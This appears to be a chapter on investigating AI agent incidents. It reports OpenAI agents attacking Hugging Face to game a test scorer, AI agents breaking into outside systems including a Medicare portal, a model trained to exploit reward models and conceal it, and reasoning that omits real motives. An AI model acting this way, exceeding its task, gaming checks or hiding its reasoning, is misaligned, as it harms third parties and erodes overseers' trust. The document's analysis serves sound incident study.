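Wijk and colleagues found a further cause, which OpenAI's three conditions leave out. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the secret "flag" that proved success, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But the agents had been told in their instructions that they would fail if they didn't use the intended method. After reading the research paper about the test, they believed the scorer would check how they had got the flag, so they attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about this check, which didn't exist. In the three-factor scheme, this is a cognitive error (a conclusion drawn from a wrong assumption) that originated in the context.

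### The claim of a hundredfold reduction

OpenAI also reports that its production set-up, meaning the system prompt (standing instructions) and surrounding software that customers get, can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. This comparison has the form of a replay, and the effect may well be large, but several gaps make the result hard to use.

OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and does not say how many runs they included, which matters because it takes many runs to show a hundredfold reduction. If agents attacked in 10 per cent of runs under the test set-up, a hundredfold reduction would mean a rate of 0.1 per cent in production. By the rule of three, 1,000 production runs without an attack would rule out only rates above 0.3 per cent, which would show a 33-fold reduction. OpenAI would need 3,000 such runs to show a hundredfold one.

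OpenAI also changed the instructions and the software together, so it's impossible to tell from the result which helped. The report describes the software as ChatGPT's in one passage and as that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in another. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested. It may not have been the experimental one, since OpenAI had stopped all work with that model by 25 July.

A well-documented result would show that customers faced a lower risk than the test set-up suggested, which is important to them. But it still wouldn't explain what made the model willing to attack when those instructions were missing.

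### Reading motives from the reasoning text

Much of what investigators know about the agents' motives comes from the agents' chains of thought. The agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer and help their peers, and some recognised that the attack was outside their task. Ezell and colleagues warn that a chain of thought doesn't always match the reasoning that produced an action.

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, gave models a multiple-choice question preceded by examples arranged so that the right answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) for the new question even when it was wrong, and they defended it with plausible arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern.

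Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They asked each question with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1.

A small calculation shows what the lower figure means for an investigator. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that a customer's threat to call a lawyer influenced a refund, and then finds no mention of the threat in the reasoning text. If the threat did influence the agent, the text would leave it out 75 per cent of the time. If it didn't, the text would leave it out every time. The chance that it did is now

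(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 43%

The silence has barely changed her estimate. She would learn much more from replaying the case without the threat.

Both experiments used questions that a model can answer without much written reasoning, and the models are now old. An agent that attacks a company over several days has more need to write down its plans. Ezell and colleagues also cite work from OpenAI in which a model openly described cheating in its reasoning before it cheated, and which found that penalising such reasoning could teach models to hide it. Wijk and colleagues mention that OpenAI tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, which makes the Hugging Face agents' statements more credible. A plan that an agent states and then carries out is good evidence of what it was trying to do, but an agent's failure to state a motive is poor evidence that it had none.

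An investigator can also test a stated motive by changing what it depends on. If agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, agents that already have the scorer's code should not attempt the attack. In the refund case, the investigator can change the purchase date in the recorded reasoning to 3 April and let the model continue from there. If the model now approves the refund, the written date determined the decision, but if it still refuses, something else did.

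### Looking for a motive inside the model

Researchers with white-box access can examine a model's internal activity as well as its output. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues published a blind trial of this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the reward models that score answers during training. One invented flaw was that reward models overrated recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. The model also learnt not to disclose this behaviour.

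Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. They could search the training data, try to provoke revealing answers, and use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can try to label. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it did not find the objective.

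This supports the idea that access matters, but four teams are very few. The successful teams had both the internals and the data, so it's unclear from the trial how much each contributed. Their task was easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the organisers had planted something for them to find. In a real case, investigators may be looking for a hidden objective that doesn't exist, and a suggestive internal pattern could mislead them.

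*AuditBench*, a 2026 collection of test models, makes such trials repeatable. It contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and an AI investigator tries to identify each one with different sets of tools. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only query the model from outside. It also found some behaviours much more easily than others, depending on how the researchers had trained them in. An AI investigator may use the internal tools less skilfully than human specialists, so these results don't contradict the earlier trial. A shop with only black-box access can still investigate a model usefully, but an inspection that finds no hidden objective can't rule one out.

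### From the driver to the company: Tempe

The three-factor scheme concentrates on the agent and its surroundings. It has no separate category for the managers who decide how to test a system, whom to put in charge of it and which warnings to act on. The aviation method that Ezell and colleagues cite as a model has such a category, called "organisational influences".

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, looked beyond the safety driver's actions in the Uber crash described earlier, which killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The driver was looking at her phone, which would have been a true and simple explanation on its own.

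NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) begins with the car's automated driving system. As Bus & Motorcoach News reports, the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying her, and each time it stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, to avoid braking for false alarms.

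These were all design choices, so the NTSB asked how Uber had made them and what it had done about the risks. Fortune (2019) reports that the Uber unit that tested the cars had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and that less than five months before the crash it had reduced the number of safety drivers per car from two to one. Uber's managers could check recordings of how drivers behaved but rarely did.

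The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that three failures by Uber contributed: inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers, and a lack of measures against drivers' growing complacency. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests, as contributing causes.

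Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This suggests that different software would have saved Herzberg, but the claim is Uber's own, and Uber had changed many parts of the software, so the result can't show which change mattered. Nobody can replay the evening with a second person in the car, so the argument about staffing rests on a mechanism: people stop paying attention to a machine that seldom needs them, and a second person might have noticed that the driver was looking down. This is weaker evidence than a controlled replay, but investigators can rarely get better evidence about the effects of managers' decisions.

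The refund investigator should ask the same kind of question about the date format. The IT staff who shortened the dates didn't know that an AI agent read them. The shop required staff to rerun the 500 fixed attempts after every change, but the people who followed this rule took "change" to mean a change to the model or its instructions, so by their reading the new date format didn't require a rerun. If the shop corrects only the dates, the next change to the order system will also reach customers untested.

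## Reporting the findings and holding someone to them

The investigator has traced the wrong refusals to a shortened date format and to a retesting rule that the shop's staff read too narrowly. Customers will benefit only if she reports this to people who can compensate them, fix the system or penalise those responsible, and gives those people the information they need to decide.

### What each reader has to decide

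| Reader | Decision | What the reader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether to order a repair or penalise the shop | When each person learnt of the error, which version of the agent and its instructions was running, how many customers it affected, and who must fix what |
| Court | Whether the shop owes this customer damages | The records of her own case, who has held them since, and the evidence that the refusal would not have happened without the fault |
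| Insurer | Whether the policy covers the loss, and what to charge next year | When the error began and when the shop found it, what it has cost, which safeguards were running, and whether one fault or several caused it |
| Customer | Whether to accept an offer, complain or sue | What went wrong with her refund, what the shop will pay and when, and whom she can challenge |

The number of faults can decide whether an insurer pays anything. Suppose the shop owes 2,000 customers £40 each in compensation, and its policy requires it to pay the first £5,000 of every event. The insurer pays £75,000 if the date format counts as a single event, but nothing if each refusal counts separately, because each £40 claim is below £5,000. The investigator should therefore describe the evidence for a common cause, including her replays with short and written-out dates.

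She should also attach the agent's instructions, because nobody can repeat her test without them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's 37-page report on the intrusion doesn't include the prompt it gave its agents, any code, or the messages the agents left each other. Hugging Face published code and evidence from its own systems, so outsiders can check its account more easily. OpenAI could still give the missing material to a regulator in confidence.

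### From a finding to a tested repair

Each finding needs one person who must fix it, a deadline, and a test that the system failed before the repair. In the shop, the IT manager could restore the written-out dates by Friday. The head of customer service could change the retesting rule to cover every system the agent reads. To test the new rule, somebody could make a harmless change to the order system's sandbox copy without warning staff, then see whether they rerun the 500 fixed attempts.

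Somebody other than the IT manager should retest the dates, using orders he hasn't seen. If 300 cases produced no errors, the upper limit on the error rate would fall to 1 per cent by the rule of three.

A retest may also show that a repair only partly worked. After Claude models broke into outside systems during hacking tests, Anthropic realised that it had never tested a model on an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. It added such a test, and its newer models still took severely harmful actions in simulated runs, though less often than Mythos 5 had. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training, but adding more exercises in good conduct to it reduced one of the faults. A company in this position should record the improvement but keep the finding open.

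Anthropic also corrected its first account. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. It then reran the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models had tended to explain away signs that the internet was real. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have based such strong claims on the models' own statements. Early reports will often contain mistakes like this, so each version needs a date, and a correction should identify the claim it replaces.

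### The terms of the METR and Redwood inquiry

Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack under terms they agreed with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit to its premises, then invited the three investigators back twice, for six days in total. It set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July.

The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The other six resemble questions that METR had published shortly before as a model for such inquiries, so readers can see what the agreement left out: how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The investigators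 also had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned repairs.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They were free to describe the main terms of the engagement, and they state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR took no fee but accepted free computing credit, which paid for the analysis.

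Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

Critics object that nobody would call such an inquiry independent in another industry. OpenAI chose the period the inquiry covered, could remove text, and could decline to invite the investigators again. The agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems fell outside the agreed dates. OpenAI could also tell the public that outsiders had investigated, while avoiding much of the scrutiny this implies. Some critics want the law to give outside investigators the kind of access air-crash investigators have.

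The investigators defend the arrangement by pointing out that OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and let them question nine researchers in some depth. OpenAI also supplied more data when they reported gaps. They think it is very valuable to bring in outsiders early, while a company is still working out what happened, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent.

The critics are right that OpenAI had too much control, but the inquiry is still useful. Investigators who want a company to invite them back have a reason to be lenient, so their damaging findings are the most credible. These investigators had nothing to gain from exaggerating the number of agents that attacked Hugging Face. Their mild descriptions of OpenAI's conduct call for more caution, and the absence of findings on subjects that the terms excluded is not evidence either way.

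### How METR's terms have varied

METR's later work at Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. The table includes *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Inquiry | What METR could see | Developer's power over the text | What the developer removed |
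|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (August) | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Could redact non-public information | Some figures, and all but 30 direct quotations from reasoning |
| Part of Anthropic's risk report (October) | Only the internal version of that report | Could redact anything or veto publication | Nothing |
| Pace of research at Anthropic (November) | Internal data and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

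The number of redactions is a poor measure of a review's independence. Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, but the reviewers knew that Anthropic could stop publication, and they had seen little secret material. METR saw much more of it in November but could publish less. It was allowed to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers can at least tell how much they have to take on trust.

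In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own development. That is a good reason to withhold them from competitors, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy, who could read the full version and check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

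METR's funding removes one conflict of interest. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they provide access and computing credit. METR still can't do this work unless developers give it access.

METR has proposed a more thorough inquiry for incidents, The Decoder reports. Developers would log every case of serious misbehaviour, and independent researchers would lead, or at least closely review, an investigation of the worst cases. The researchers would be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. They would also judge whether the planned fixes address the causes. Wijk and colleagues had only part of this access at OpenAI.

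METR had documented 44 incidents across the major developers by May 2026. If a full inquiry takes weeks or months, researchers can't conduct one for every incident, so somebody has to choose which incidents to investigate fully. The proposal would work better if someone other than the developer made that choice.

### Learning and blame

People explain their mistakes more freely when the explanation can't be used against them, but a victim may need that explanation to win compensation. American law partly solves this problem for air crashes. The NTSB, which also investigated the Uber crash, reports on the accident, but no part of its report can be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from it. The airline and the manufacturer can therefore help establish the cause without fearing that the NTSB's conclusion will decide a claim against them.

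The protection covers only the Board's own report, including its analysis and its finding of probable cause. The factual reports of individual investigators can go before a jury, so the victims' lawyers can use the measurements but have to hire experts to argue what they mean. The rule applies only to damages suits, so it doesn't protect an airline from its regulator. Anyone can read the Board's report, including competitors who fly the same aircraft.

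A company can get a different kind of protection by having its lawyers run the investigation. In the United States, legal privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects documents prepared because of expected litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. A customer who sues the refund shop could still demand the agent's logs, but the shop might refuse to hand over the consultant's report explaining them.

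The protection can fail. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a forensic report on a data breach, even though a law firm had directed the work, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people involved in responding to data breaches for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023) and found that, because of this risk, lawyers often discourage forensic firms from putting findings and recommendations in writing. Engineers then learn less about how to prevent another breach.

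The aviation rule is the better model for AI because it gives the public the full analysis in return for the protection, while privilege lets a company have the protection and publish nothing. The shop could keep its lawyers' advice on liability in a separate document and give the timeline, the replays and the list of repairs to everyone who has to act on them. If it marked everything as privileged, the IT manager might never find out why he has to change the dates back.

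### Would an AI investigation board help?

In the 2010s, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board, partly modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board. A board with legal powers could choose which incidents to investigate, set its own dates, demand records, and publish without the company's approval. Those powers would remove most of the objections to the inquiry at OpenAI.

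The people who best understand a new model usually work for its developer. The NTSB faces the same problem with aircraft. It lets the manufacturer and the airline send technical staff to help gather facts, keeps out lawyers and insurers, and writes the analysis itself. An AI board could do the same, though it would also need its own computers and the right to run the model on them.

AI agents also make errors far more often than aircraft crash, so a board would need a high threshold for taking a case, such as a break-in at an outside organisation, a death, or one flaw that harms thousands of people. It couldn't help a customer with a single wrong refusal, who needs a consumer ombudsman.

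A board modelled on the NTSB could not order repairs either, since the NTSB can only recommend them. But US law requires the Secretary of Transportation to respond within 90 days to recommendations the NTSB makes to the department. If a developer had to reply publicly to each recommendation, it would find it harder to ignore one, and a regulator could use the reply to decide what to enforce.

The nearest American precedent in computing was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government created in 2022. It combined officials with industry experts and could not compel evidence. It still called Microsoft's security culture inadequate in 2024, after hackers linked to China had read American officials' email. Then, in January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into telephone companies. The Microsoft report is evidence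 that a board can be frank without legal powers over companies, but the dismissals are a stronger argument for creating one by statute, with fixed terms for its members.

Such a board would be worth having for the few incidents that reach outsiders. Until one exists, invited inquiries like METR's are much better than a company's own account alone.

### Cruise and the fact nobody said aloud

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

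Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash. They planned to let the video show the dragging, so they didn't mention it, but connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented safety information.

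Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong, and published the result. The lawyers found no proof that staff had set out to deceive the regulators. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. The penalties came in 2024:

- $112,500 to California's utilities commission;
- $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency;
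- a criminal fine of $500,000, under an agreement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

These add up to about $2.1 million, which was small for a company of that size. The suspension cost far more because it stopped the driverless service in California, and Cruise soon halted its cars in the rest of the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Other costs and competition contributed to that decision, so it can't be attributed to the disclosure alone.

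### OpenAI's email to Services Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent with a task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read public and non-public data. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learnt of this from an email 83 days later. (Counts of 84 days start from 18 June, the date in the United States at the time.)

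Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from almost 100 pages of messages that the government tabled in parliament. The entry for 1 September comes from Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia.

| Date in eastern Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after a review of past runs |
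| 1 September | OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meets the deputy prime minister, and the breach does not come up |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff at Services Australia start to assess the email, which they found in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told |

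At most 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. Better monitoring could have shortened the time before the incident was recorded, but the time after that depended on what people at OpenAI did with information they already had. The company had recorded the breach almost three weeks before the meeting on 1 September, although the meeting doesn't prove that Altman himself knew of it.

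The email described a "security vulnerability" and said that an OpenAI model had used it to read internal files. It also said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing. But an agency told of a vulnerability will first check whether it exists. An email headed "Our AI agent broke into your server on 19 June" would probably have reached a senior official sooner. As with Cruise's video, the worst fact was available, but the recipient could easily miss its importance.

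OpenAI did have to answer for the delay at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Pearlman's (2026) *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, instead of Altman, and that Kwon apologised. According to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza. "Musimy jeszcze wiele zrobić, aby odbudować zaufanie"*, which draws on the BBC, he explained that staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and looked for their technical counterparts. He said OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident, and that it had told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours.

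A member of parliament also asked whether OpenAI had used AI to write the email. Kwon said he didn't think so, but would check. Antena 3, citing Guardian Australia, reports that the legal and security teams had used AI for some of the wording and layout, and that people had checked the final text. This matters less than the delay, but it shows the value of a forum whose members can ask questions, because a written report would have covered the point only if somebody had thought to include it.

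HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that OpenAI was not expected to face any penalty. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that officials released the 18 recommendations from the government's review but not its findings. Most of the timeline is public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents.

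### How long disclosure usually takes

The security company Manifold Security has compiled a ledger of 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions their operators hadn't intended. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the main results as of 30 October 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the incidents (about 14) came with a full account of the root cause, and 12 per cent (about seven) with the exact model and version.

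This count comes from Manifold, which sells security for AI and had to decide what counts as a "full" root cause. But the selection of cases probably makes disclosure look faster than it is. The ledger can't include incidents that companies never disclosed, and it includes the most recent ones only if they were disclosed quickly. An incident from mid-September had to become public within about six weeks to be counted. The median also combines the time a company took to notice an incident with the time it then stayed silent. In the Medicare case, the company took roughly eight weeks to notice and stayed silent for roughly four more.

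### Reporting laws and their deadlines

Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to the authorities, though each covers only certain companies and certain harms.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, after a serious incident | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice from December 2027 or August 2028, with the postponed rules for high-risk systems |
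| California, SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models, after a critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of such models, after a safety incident | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

Under Article 73, providers also must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the incident's causes until they have informed the authorities. They can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. Both rules would help an investigator, because a hasty repair can destroy evidence of the fault. Illinois will require audits from 2028. A returning auditor could check whether a developer has made the repairs it promised, which the original incident report can't show.

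These deadlines generally run from the time a company learns of an incident, so in the Services Australia case they wouldn't have covered the weeks before OpenAI noticed the breach. Counted from 12 August, a 15-day deadline would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before the email, and a 72-hour deadline on 15 August.

But the Medicare breach probably wouldn't have triggered California's reporting duty. SB 53 mainly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Reading an agency's statistical files is far less serious than that. A report under the law would also have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the victim. Lawmakers who want victims to hear promptly should require companies to notify victims directly,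 even when unauthorised access has caused no injury.

Australia may do some of this. On 10 November 2026, its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all 18 recommendations of the review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that immediate reporting will become mandatory, but the text that Bot Mutiny quotes only asks the government to "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no duty and set no start date. Legislation is due in 2027.

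The government is also considering penalties. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* describes a possible offence of failing to prevent harm, which could apply to a developer that didn't take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing damage. HeadTopics adds that companies which report on time are expected to receive some protection. Combining the penalty with this protection makes sense if the protection covers only the late or imperfect safeguards a company admits to, and ends if the company conceals something. Otherwise, a developer could rely on prompt reporting instead of securing its agents.

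These laws probably don't cover the refund shop, because its agent handles refunds for coats and isn't a frontier model. The shop's customers depend on ordinary consumer law and on what its board is willing to enforce. The board could require the shop to tell affected customers within 48 hours of learning that a flaw has cost them money, even if the cause is still unknown. It could also ask the finance director to bring the list of repairs to every meeting until someone who didn't make them has retested each one.
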